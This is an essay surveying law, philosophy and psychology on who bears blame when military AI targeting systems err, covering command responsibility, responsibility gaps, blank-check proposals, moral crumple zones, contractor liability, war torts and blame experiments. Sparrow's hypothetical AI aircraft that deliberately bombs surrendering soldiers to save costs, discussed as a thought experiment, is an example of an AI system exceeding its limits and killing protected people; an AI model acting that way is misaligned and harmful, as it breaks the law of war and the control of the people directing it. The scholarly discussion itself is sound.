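Command responsibility and accessory liability both depend on someone else's crime. Katanga helped people who meant to attack villagers, but Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that AI "lacks the capacity for agency or intent". If a program wrongly identifies a man as a fighter and the analyst honestly believes it, there may be no criminal whom the commander failed to control or the programmer helped. In one passage, Scharf and Bazzy would also extend accessory liability to people who only "should have known"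 that they were enabling such a system, although Katanga's conviction rested on what he actually knew.

Their wide definition of a commander is also hard to reconcile with earlier cases. The Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Delalić because influence is not the same as control, and most programmers have less control over a strike than he had over the war effort.

There may be less reason to treat a decision-support system as a digital subordinate than an autonomous weapon, because a person still approves each target. Scharf and Bazzy are right that blaming only the analysts would miss the people who authorised such hasty checks. But a prosecutor could investigate those people by asking what they knew about the people the program was selecting, without treating the program as anyone's subordinate.

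### A recommender that is wrong 5 percent of the time

Liability depends heavily on exactly what the commander knew, as an example with invented numbers shows. A program recommends 100 lorries as targets in a month. The commander has read test results showing that 5 percent of its recommendations are wrong. Officers check each lorry as well as they can and find no sign of a mistake, and the commander approves all the strikes, one at a time. Five of the lorries turn out to have been carrying civilians.

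The commander could have predicted this. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 recommendations are right is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. The commander was therefore more than 99 percent certain that at least one recommendation would be wrong, which sounds like the virtual certainty that ICC judges require.

But the crime is directing an attack against civilians, and the commander had good reason to think each lorry was a military target. Knowing that the list probably includes some civilian lorries is different from knowing that a particular lorry is civilian. A commander whose human scouts are wrong one time in 20 is in the same position, and few people would call that commander a war criminal for continuing to use scouts. The argument for guilt would be stronger if the commander had approved the whole list with one signature.

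The 5 percent figure doesn't establish command responsibility either, because it is a rate of mistakes and not of crimes. Certain other facts would change the result:

| Added fact | Direct liability if intent is required | Direct liability if recklessness is enough | Command responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| The commander skipped a check that would have caught most errors | Probably not liable | Possibly liable | Not liable unless a subordinate committed a crime |
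| The program is usually wrong about this type of lorry | Probably not liable | Probably liable | Depends on what the subordinates knew |
| An analyst has shown the commander that this lorry is carrying a family | Liable | Liable | Not needed |
| A crew knowingly attacked a civilian lorry, and the commander ignored the report | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

Suppose the commander knew that ten more minutes checking each lorry would have caught four of the five errors, and had the time, but skipped the check to get through more targets. The error rate is the same as before, but the commander has taken an avoidable risk with other people's lives. In the United States, this commander might also face a charge of dereliction of duty.

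Errors may also be concentrated in one type of target. Suppose the program has made ten errors in 200 recommendations, so its overall error rate is still 5 percent, but eight of those errors came from the ten times it recommended a water lorry. A commander who knows this and approves a strike on another one is probably attacking civilians and has good reason to realise it. That looks like recklessness, although an 80 percent chance of error is not virtual certainty.

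In the last row, the program hardly matters. The crew committed an ordinary war crime, and the commander failed to act on it.

The commander also needs to know what the 5 percent measures. It might mean that the program misclassifies 5 percent of lorries, military and civilian alike. In a district with 100 military lorries and 900 civilian ones, it would then flag 95 military lorries and 45 civilian ones. Almost a third of the 140 lorries on its list would be civilian, even though the program was "95 percent accurate". A commander who understood this and approved the list without further checks might well be reckless. A commander who had never been taught it might at most be negligent, which is another reason to take Jenks and Roff's demand for training seriously.

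The reported 10 percent error rate for Lavender doesn't show whether anyone committed a crime. The reported 20-second checks could matter more, as could anything the officers in charge learned about who was actually dying.

### What a commander needs to be able to do

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, uses the doctrine to work out how much control an autonomous weapon should leave to people. Miller, a U.S. Army lawyer, points out that commanders don't control every shot their soldiers fire. They control the operation as a whole, through training, rules of engagement and limits on where and when their forces may act. He argues that an autonomous weapon should allow its commander a similar kind of control, and sets three conditions. Commanders must be able to:

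- understand what the weapon can and can't do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least the time and the area in which it operates;
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

Miller offers these conditions as a definition of "meaningful human control", a phrase that many states use in UN talks on autonomous weapons and that American delegates have criticised as ambiguous. A weapon could meet the conditions even if nobody could contact it after launch, for example because the enemy was jamming its communications.

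Limiting the time and area is fairly easy. Investigating may be much harder, because even a program's designers can't always explain why it chose a particular target. For the lorry program, someone would at least have to keep the data behind each recommendation.

Miller argues that the duties to train forces, investigate incidents and correct problems make accountability possible even when nobody foresaw what the weapon did. That is plausible if accountability includes losing a command or facing a charge of dereliction. But his conditions don't overcome Spadaro's objection, because a commander who had this control and neglected to use it would still not be liable under command responsibility unless a subordinate had committed a crime.

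Philosophers also use command responsibility as a moral idea, in which people who supervise an AI system can be morally responsible for the harm it does, much as officers are for what their troops do. Scharf and Bazzy cite work by Ann-Katrien Oimann and Adriana Salatino, who compare this idea with psychological research. Oimann and Salatino find it sound in theory but have serious concerns about how it would work in practice, though they don't think these concerns rule it out.

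The moral version avoids the main legal obstacle, since we can blame someone for supervising badly without finding that the machine committed a crime. But this blame is fair only if the supervisor had a real chance to supervise. An analyst with 20 seconds for each name and little access to the evidence may not have had that chance. In that case, more of the blame should go to whoever decided 20 seconds was enough.

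## If no commander is culpable, who should bear the blame?

An autonomous weapon may kill people it should not, even though its commander was careful, well trained and properly informed. Some philosophers think it would be unfair to blame anyone for such deaths, and that this is a reason not to use the weapons at all. Others think many people deserve blame, but that armies and the public tend to blame the wrong ones.

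### The argument for a gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with the idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With ordinary products, the operating instructions determine who has control. If people use a candle normally and burn down their house, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Matthias also imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the loss.

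Matthias argues that machines that learn will make such cases common. Suppose the vehicle steers itself and remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross. If it drives into a hole, the operator gave no bad command, and the programmer can say that the program was sound and the mistake came from what the vehicle learned on Mars. The makers of a neural network can't read and correct it line by line, as they could a traditional program, because it stores what it has learned in a mass of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. They can only test it. If it keeps learning by trial and error after delivery, it may change after the tests, and it has to make some mistakes to learn. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such machines, so he concludes that it must find a new way to deal with the gap if it wants to avoid blaming people unjustly.

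Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar thought the basis of an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. In a just war, someone must be able to answer for the people killed.
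2. The programmers can't fairly answer for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't either, if the weapon really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine can't, because nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the minimum respect owed to the enemy. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that *typically* cause such deaths. He objects to anti-personnel mines for the same reason.

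The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the people who use it anyway take on the responsibility. A weapon that learns may also do things that its programmers never predicted or encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

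The obvious alternative is the officer who sent the weapon into action. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and answers for the deaths if they do. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for existing weapons, but thinks it becomes unfair once a weapon makes its own choices, because the officer would be answering for decisions they didn't control.

That leaves the machine. People could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

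Both arguments cover praise as well as blame. Matthias counts gratitude and praise among the responses that require responsibility, and Sparrow says that his points about punishment also apply to reward. If the aircraft had spared the soldiers at great risk to itself, nobody could have claimed credit, which would be an achievement gap. This seems much less serious than a gap in blame, because an unlawful killing has victims, whereas nobody is wronged when a medal that no one earned is not awarded.

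### Does the weapon really choose?

Matthias's argument requires only a machine whose behaviour people can't fully predict. Many existing systems fit that description, but unpredictability alone doesn't seem to remove responsibility. A drunk driver can't predict whether the car will hit anyone, but is still to blame if it does. Blame depends on whether the driver knew or should have known about the risk, and on whether they had a good reason to take it.

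Matthias gives statistics little weight because they can't guarantee that a machine won't err, but a commander can be responsible without that guarantee. A commander who knows a weapon's error rate can judge whether the risk is acceptable in an empty strait or a crowded town, and can answer for that judgment, even without knowing which strike will go wrong. If the risk was reasonable and the strike still went wrong, perhaps nobody is to blame, as with the vehicle lost on Mars, even though the loss is far worse.

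Sparrow's argument requires a weapon that makes real choices. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, rejects his argument as flawed.

The weapon must be free enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not free enough to bear any itself, and these requirements are in tension. Sparrow replies that child soldiers are already in this position. They make decisions their commanders don't fully control, but they don't understand enough to deserve punishment.

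Child soldiers do show that such a middle position is possible. But when a child soldier kills civilians, most people readily blame the adult who armed the child. Sparrow could answer that the adult is to blame for using children, not for each killing. Even so, his own conclusion seems to imply that someone is to blame. If it is wrong to use a weapon when nobody can be held responsible for its choices, then an officer who uses one anyway has done wrong and can be held responsible for using it.

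Sparrow's description also probably fits no current weapon. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, pointed out that the machine must be sophisticated enough to choose its own ends but unable to feel pleasure or pain, and that no military robot at the time qualified. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, still takes for granted that present and near-future systems are not agents and don't make decisions in any meaningful sense. Modern machine learning makes weapons less predictable, but this brings them closer to Matthias's description than to Sparrow's.

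### Too many people to blame

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that AI doesn't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. It also distinguishes the supposed gap from the problem of many hands. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had made mistakes. It was very hard to work out each person's share of the responsibility, but that doesn't mean nobody was responsible.

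Most failures of military AI will probably resemble the ferry more than Sparrow's aircraft. If the lorry in the imaginary strike was carrying a family, an investigator could look at the analyst who reported rockets, the officer who approved the target, the people who tested the program, and whoever decided how many targets the headquarters should approve each day. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* calls this "responsibility abundance". Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* answers Sparrow by placing autonomous weapons within the military chain of command.

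The chain of command is a sensible place to look, because armed forces already assign duties to particular posts, including training the operator, authorising the weapon and defining the area in which it may attack. But investigators may find that a dozen people were each slightly careless and conclude that none did enough wrong to deserve punishment, leaving the victims with nobody held to account.

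### Setting the limits before launch

Wood defends even "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or stop after launch. He argues that people can control them through the limits they set beforehand. His example is an office thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the room to suit. The owner can change the settings only early in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The owner could have set the thermostat with the colleague in mind that morning but forgot, and the thermostat had no way to account for the colleague itself. In Wood's view, the owner had control and failed to use it properly.

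For a weapon, the settings are the area, the time and the kinds of target. If officers choose them well, the weapon is "will-extending", meaning it carries out what they intended. Wood contrasts such weapons with "will-offloading" systems. On this account, officers answer for the limits they set, even if they couldn't have known which object the weapon would strike.

This works best when the limits largely determine the targets. An officer who sends a weapon to attack warships in a closed stretch of sea for two hours has more or less chosen what it will hit. On a road used by both soldiers and families, the officer can choose the road and the hour, but who dies will depend on how well the weapon can tell military lorries from civilian ones. If it can't do this reliably, the officer is to blame for launching it there. Wood's defence of these weapons therefore supports their use only within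 fairly strict limits.

Wood also assumes that everyone acts in good faith, including the people who develop and test the weapons. If someone had falsified a weapon's test results, an officer could set sensible limits for it and still have much less control than it seemed. Most of the blame would then belong to the person who falsified the results.

### Signing a blank check

Champagne and Tonkens accept that it would be unfair to blame the programmers and pointless to blame the machine. They propose that someone of very high rank, such as a president or a general, accept blame in advance for whatever the autonomous weapons do. This would be a non-negotiable condition of holding the office, and the prestige of the office would be the reward. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The person needs no causal connection to a particular killing beyond this agreement.

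Champagne and Tonkens compare a general's responsibility for a robot's actions to the link between a word and its object. The word "chair" refers to chairs only because people agree that it does, and people can likewise agree that a general is responsible for what a robot does. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but they think informed consent makes it fair. A ship's captain already accepts blame for the officers under her as part of the job. The person who agrees to take the blame would also get the credit for a robot's good deeds. Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse using such weapons, and argue only that if a military does use them, someone can take responsibility.

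Consent makes some burdens fair. A person who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend doesn't, but that doesn't make the guarantor dishonest. Similarly, a general could agree to resign or to face the victims' relatives if a weapon committed an atrocity, and it would be fair to hold the general to that. But signing an agreement can't make anyone guilty. Whether the general deserves blame depends on whether they were careless in approving the weapon, and the signature doesn't change that.

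The blank check can therefore create accountability, and perhaps a duty to pay, but not blame. Champagne and Tonkens include imprisonment among the possible penalties, but imprisoning someone who had done nothing wrong would be very hard to justify. Losing a post, or losing a medal as some Australian commanders did, is easier to defend.

Champagne and Tonkens also expect their proposal to act as a deterrent, since a general who will be punished for a robot's crimes has a good reason to insist on proper testing. If no officer is willing to sign, there is little point in building the weapons, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would. They answer the cynical objection that there will always be another volunteer by arguing that people learn from disasters, so volunteers should become rarer after each one.

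The cynic has a stronger case than they allow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon has a 1 percent chance of committing an atrocity each month and that a general holds the post for two years. The chance of at least one atrocity is then 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21 percent. Nearly four out of five generals would enjoy the prestige without having to take the blame for an atrocity. An ambitious officer might well accept those odds, and the officers who take the risk least seriously may be the most willing to sign.

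The threat of punishment would also give the general a strong reason to deny that the strike happened or to say that the enemy did it. Unless someone independent investigated, the victims might end up worse off than if nobody had signed anything. And if the person who signed is a president, it isn't clear who would carry out the punishment. It might work better for the general to promise only to explain publicly what happened, apologise, and see that the fault is corrected. This would be a weaker deterrent, but it would also give the general less reason to cover up the strike.

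### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries about blame falling on people who had little power and never agreed to be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident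 would have been minor "except for human failures". Yet managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers had also followed orders to cut corners when testing valves.

The operators did make serious mistakes, and people in a moral crumple zone needn't be innocent. Elish complains that the search for causes tends to stop with them. In a military team, the search might stop with an analyst who had 20 seconds for each target and never reach whoever set that pace.

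Sparrow's responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible, can help create Elish's crumple zone, where the wrong person is held responsible. After a terrible strike, people want someone to blame, and the operator is the easiest person to find. The blank check could also put responsibility on the wrong person. Champagne and Tonkens would let frontline soldiers formally state whether they are willing to use the weapons, and so whether they accept part of the responsibility, but a corporal whose sergeant is waiting for a signature is much less free to refuse than a general considering a promotion.

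People may also be tempted to blame the machine. This may spare the operator, but it also spares everyone else involved. In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012), Hellström predicted that people would blame robots more as the robots became able to do more by themselves. He suggested studying this tendency so that designers could counteract it.

### "A human makes the final decision"

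Governments have mostly responded to these worries by promising human control, in terms that leave them considerable discretion. Campaigners had long asked for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, but by 2025 the UN expert group on these weapons was using "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead. Wood thinks the wording probably changed because some states found the older phrase too political, and he regards the new one as a development of the same idea.

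The 2023 US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon, see its status and switch it on and off. Neither this wording nor the UN group's clearly requires a person to approve each target.

American policy has put more emphasis on speed in 2026. According to ARI, an American advocacy group, the Pentagon's January AI strategy called for adopting AI at "wartime speed". ARI also reports that, in a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to keep the full capabilities of Anthropic's technology and would not accept the safety limits the company wanted.

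What a promise that "a human makes the final decision" means for the officer who decides depends on the officer's working conditions. If the officer has time to check a target, access to the evidence and the freedom to say no, the promise gives the officer real power, and it is fair to expect the officer to answer for using it. If the officer has none of these, the promise mainly determines in advance who will be blamed. The public will be told that a human approved the strike, but may not learn how little information that person had.

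The word "final" also draws attention away from earlier decisions. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency in targeting as spread across many places and networked systems. In 2007, Sparrow described a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asked whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the display was wrong. He expected human approval to prevent a responsibility gap only in the short to medium term, because faster combat and jammed communications would pressure armed forces to give up human approval.

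In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon could kill. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. ARI argues that without a few seconds to think, a supervisor will approve attacks without scrutiny.

Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on a friendly ship, but it is far too little to find out who is in a lorry. An officer working at that pace could approve 720 targets an hour, and the record would show a human decision for every one. A legal minimum could therefore make the crumple zone worse if armed forces treated it as all the time an officer needs.

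ARI's other proposal would help the officer more. It would require developers to show, before the military buys a system, how they tested it, what data they trained it on and how it is known to fail. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. A government that wants its pledge to be fair should also say who decides how much time and evidence the officer gets, because that person influences the decision on every target on the list.

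### Contractors and the officials who buy from them

American military contractors have much more protection than carmakers do against lawsuits from people injured by dangerous defects in their products. In the leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

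The US Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that only the contractor knew of. It reasoned that designing such equipment involves trading safety against combat performance, and that the government should make that choice. If contractors had to pay for the results, they would charge the government higher prices.

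These conditions are easier to meet for a helicopter hatch than for software that learns. An official can approve a drawing of a hatch, but it is hard to specify precisely how a neural network will behave in a city it has no data on. Contractors might therefore have a weaker defence when such software fails. This would probably matter more to injured American soldiers than to foreign civilians, who face many other obstacles to suing in an American court.

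In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) writes that taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians suffer the consequences of defects in contractors' products. Contractors still want their products to work so that they can win more contracts, but they also have every incentive to exaggerate what the products can do. Anthropic was an exception, telling the Pentagon that its model Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the model a supply chain risk. The rule in *Boyle* rewards contractors for giving warnings, but a company that watched this dispute might decide not to give any. Crootof concludes that nobody should rely on private companies to prevent the misuse of military AI.

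The officials who approve the weapons are a better choice, and Jenks and Roff aim their "acquisition accountability" at them. These officials may have months to study test results, while the officer who uses the weapon may have seconds. If the tests showed that a program mistakes buses for troop carriers when the sun is low, they were in the best position to do something about it.

One difficulty with the proposal is that almost any failure can look foreseeable after a disaster, so a court would have to ask what the reviewers could have known at the time. Another is that reviewers might protect themselves by approving a weapon only under conditions too narrow for any commander to keep to in a real battle. The blame would then return to the commander, much as Sparrow's programmers pass it to their customers by issuing a warning. A warning should count in the reviewers' favour only if a commander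 could realistically act on it.

It also isn't obvious why the officials should be liable instead of the commander, as Jenks and Roff suggest. If both knew about the problem with the buses, both are to blame. Dismissal seems more suitable than prison for an official whose review was honest but poor. Armed forces could also do more to reward good reviews, since an official who rejects a dangerous weapon may save many lives.

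### When the state pays

State responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual, but it does require an internationally wrongful act. A strike should rarely be hard to attribute to the state, since the state's own forces launched the weapon. A breach of the state's obligations is harder to establish. If the officers took every feasible precaution and reasonably believed that the lorry held rockets, the state may have broken no rule and may owe the family nothing.

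Crootof thinks state responsibility should require a wrongful act, but that this requirement leaves a loophole for accidents. Even when a state is responsible, individual victims are not guaranteed compensation.

Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, first addressed this problem for autonomous weapons. She concentrates on the hard case, in which a weapon's action amounts to a serious violation of international humanitarian law although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She argues that nobody should be criminally liable in such a case.

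Her solution borrows from tort law, the part of civil law that requires people to compensate those they injure. The state would be held responsible for a "war tort" even though no individual had committed a war crime. In 2026 she argued for compensating civilians for wartime accidents, whether or not AI was involved.

Making the state pay for civilian deaths caused by either autonomous weapons or human crews is better than making it pay only for those caused by autonomous weapons. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills five civilians in every thousand strikes and human crews kill eight. If the state had to pay only for the deaths caused by the weapon, it would have a financial reason to use the crews, who kill more people.

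Compensation has an advantage over most of the other proposals because it doesn't require finding a culprit first. In August 2021 an American strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the United States called it a tragic mistake. Under a general scheme, the victims' relatives would have been entitled to compensation without proving that anyone had committed a crime. Investigators could also ask what went wrong without every answer putting somebody at risk of prison, so witnesses might be more honest.

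Whether the scheme would make armed forces more careful depends partly on which budget the money comes from. A payment from the national treasury would hardly trouble the people who choose the targets, but one from the air force's own budget might. A rich state might still treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war. The biggest obstacle is that the states that fight most would have to agree to the scheme. Crootof admits that calling for more accountability in 2026 "feels like shouting into the wind".

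Sparrow would also find money alone inadequate, because he thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A compensation scheme could partly meet this demand by requiring the state to explain how it chose the target, what checks it made, and who decided those checks were enough.

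## How do people divide credit and blame between humans and machines?

Investigators, colleagues and voters will blame somebody when a machine makes a mistake, even though philosophers disagree about who deserves it. Psychologists mostly study how people assign this blame with vignettes, short stories after which participants rate how much blame or responsibility each party deserves. Most participants are willing to put some blame on machines. How much they blame the humans depends on the machine's role in the story, and on whether researchers compare the machine's human partner with someone working alone or someone working with another human.

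### Launching or cancelling a strike

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, adapted a dilemma from the 2016 film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile would kill terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but it might also kill a child. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. Each of 720 people recruited online read that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had either launched or cancelled the strike. They then said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated how much blame the decision-maker deserved, from 0 to 100.

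Only 22 percent thought the decision they read about was wrong. But 26 percent condemned the pilot for cancelling and 15 percent for launching, while for the machines the figures were 20 and 28 percent. Blame followed the same pattern. After the researchers allowed for overall differences between the agents and between the decisions, the pilot got 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines got 7.2 points less. This is a small effect, with a Cohen's d of 0.22. (Cohen's d divides the difference between groups by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

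In two further experiments by Malle and colleagues, participants thought the pilot, the drone and the AI were about equally obliged to launch, so the difference in blame probably doesn't come from a belief that humans have a stronger duty to do so. The first of these experiments, with 549 people, also found the same pattern of blame (d = 0.26). Malle and colleagues favor the explanation that people see the pilot as part of a chain of command. On this account, following an approved plan excuses the pilot for launching, and going against it makes cancelling harder to excuse.

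The last experiment, with 556 people, gave this explanation some support. When the commanders in the story left the decision entirely to the pilot, the extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20 points to 8.5, although this change just missed statistical significance. The researchers also called the drone "autonomous" only once instead of throughout, and the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant. If the wording made the difference, the official description of a weapon may also affect who gets blamed for what it does.

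These results describe only people who accept that a machine can be blamed. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded participants whose comments showed that they rejected this idea. They made up 29 percent of those who read about the AI and 51 percent of those who read about the drone.

Most participants wanted the strike to go ahead and blamed the pilot for stopping it, even though a crew may need moral courage to refuse to fire.

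Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based an experiment on Sparrow's imaginary war crime, with 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the scenario, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

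Kneer and Christen's participants were quite willing to hold a robot morally responsible for deaths, although Sparrow had written that people "typically baulk" at this. The participants also partly excused the human who worked with the machine, and in the EMEX2 story the only such human is the general who sent it. Kneer and Christen point out that this should worry philosophers who think a human usually is to blame, because the public may excuse that person. An officer might benefit from a press release saying that a weapon "decided" to attack, even if no current weapon meaningfully decides anything.

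### Officer cadets with an AI on the screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment funded by the Australian Army that measured decisions rather than blame. The researchers asked 81 trainee officers to act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and had to shoot or hold fire. They were under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. The researchers also varied the stranger's clothing or gender, and added labels to some clips like those of a vision AI, which marks and names objects on a screen. Some of the labels were right and others were wrong.

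The labels made no significant difference to whether the cadets chose correctly, in either sharp or blurred footage. The object the stranger was carrying mattered far more. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues estimate how cadets would respond to sharp footage of a stranger in military clothing when the label was wrong. The cadets would choose correctly 94 percent of the time if the stranger had a rifle, but only 32 percent of the time if the stranger had the unusually shaped camera, which means they would shoot about two out of three people holding it.

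The cadets' own accounts were different. When the footage was blurred and the label was wrong, 45 percent said the label had made their decision worse, and when the label was right, 38 percent said it had helped. They also stayed very confident in their wrong choices. A gunner who tells an investigator that the software was misleading may therefore be sincere but wrong about what caused the error.

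With 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Dobos and colleagues also think their instructions, which warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, may have affected the result.

Advice has had more influence in other experiments. UC Merced's *Study* describes simulated drone strikes in which participants made a choice, heard a robot's unreliable advice and then chose again. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent on the first choice to about 50 percent on the final one. In *Influence of AI behavior*, cadets played drone operators and had to weigh enemy targets against the risk to others.

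*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) found that the AI's input influenced participants' decisions in morally difficult cases. Participants also reported feeling less responsible when they had an AI's support, whether it was aggressive or cautious. One plausible reason for the difference between labels and advice is that a label only names an object the gunner can already see, while advice tells the operator what to do about it.

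### When a person and a machine share a mistake

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people hold a human more responsible when their teammate is an AI than when it is another human. They ran four experiments with 1,801 people in total, all set in a bank's lending department. In the first, 302 people imagined approving loans with either an AI or a colleague. In the scenario, an audit then found that their team had discriminated against applicants, but did not show who caused the problem. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between themselves and their teammate. They assigned themselves 48 points out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and 41 when it was a colleague (d = 0.24).

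That difference is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the AI teammate would have taken more responsibility only about 57 percent of the time. The effect was larger in the second experiment, in which 602 people judged a stranger. They gave the stranger about 65 points for responsibility when the teammate was an AI. When the teammate was human, they gave 51 if the team had falsified clients' finances and 54 if it had misnumbered some files.

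Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to act than a human colleague. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44 percent of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen their ratings to justify those earlier answers. Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI did not make people feel their own worth was threatened, and the extent to which they thought their teammate had a mind did not explain how they divided responsibility.

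The slider also limits what these results show, because every point of blame taken from the AI had to go to the human. Participants could not blame the bank, the managers or the company that built the software, although in a real case these may deserve the most blame.

Separate ratings avoid this problem. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI tells a person to make money, and the person independently decides to hack banks. Participants gave the person an average of 94 points of blame and the AI 25. They probably saw little excuse for the person, who had chosen to commit the crime.

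In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied how people assign blame when a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harmful outcome. Their three experiments, with 628 people, used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm more than whoever had followed one, and it made no difference whether the offender was a human or a machine. In the third experiment, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

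*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments about bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same decision and expected both to justify it. But they assigned humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern the present and future, such as duties.

### Correcting the wrong adviser

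Human-machine teams may use several AI systems and may not learn the results of their decisions until much later. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. The 26 players in their analysis each commanded five aircraft over six games of up to seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Neither gave ideal advice. Players did best if they sent their defenders late and gradually, while the timing of their attacks mattered less. They saw their final score only at the end of each game.

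After a bad game, many players delayed their attacks but kept the same defence, in effect correcting the attack adviser even though the defence adviser's advice had done more damage. After a good game, they were more likely to keep the timing of their attacks the same.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, but they inferred it from the players' actions. A player who has just lost might hold aircraft back out of caution without blaming either adviser. The mistake still matters in practice, because a headquarters that reacted to a bad strike by tightening the wrong check would leave the real fault in place, regardless of whom its officers blamed.

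### Who gets the credit?

Far fewer of these experiments cover success. In the main exception, *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility while another car with right of way approaches. An AI assistant is either switched off or warns the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The driver then crashes or avoids the crash. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were, from −100 to 100.

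An active assistant took on some of the responsibility, and much more of it for the good outcome:

| Effect of switching the assistant on | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's responsibility | Down 28 points | Down 43 points |
| Assistant's responsibility | Up 47 points | Up 137 points |

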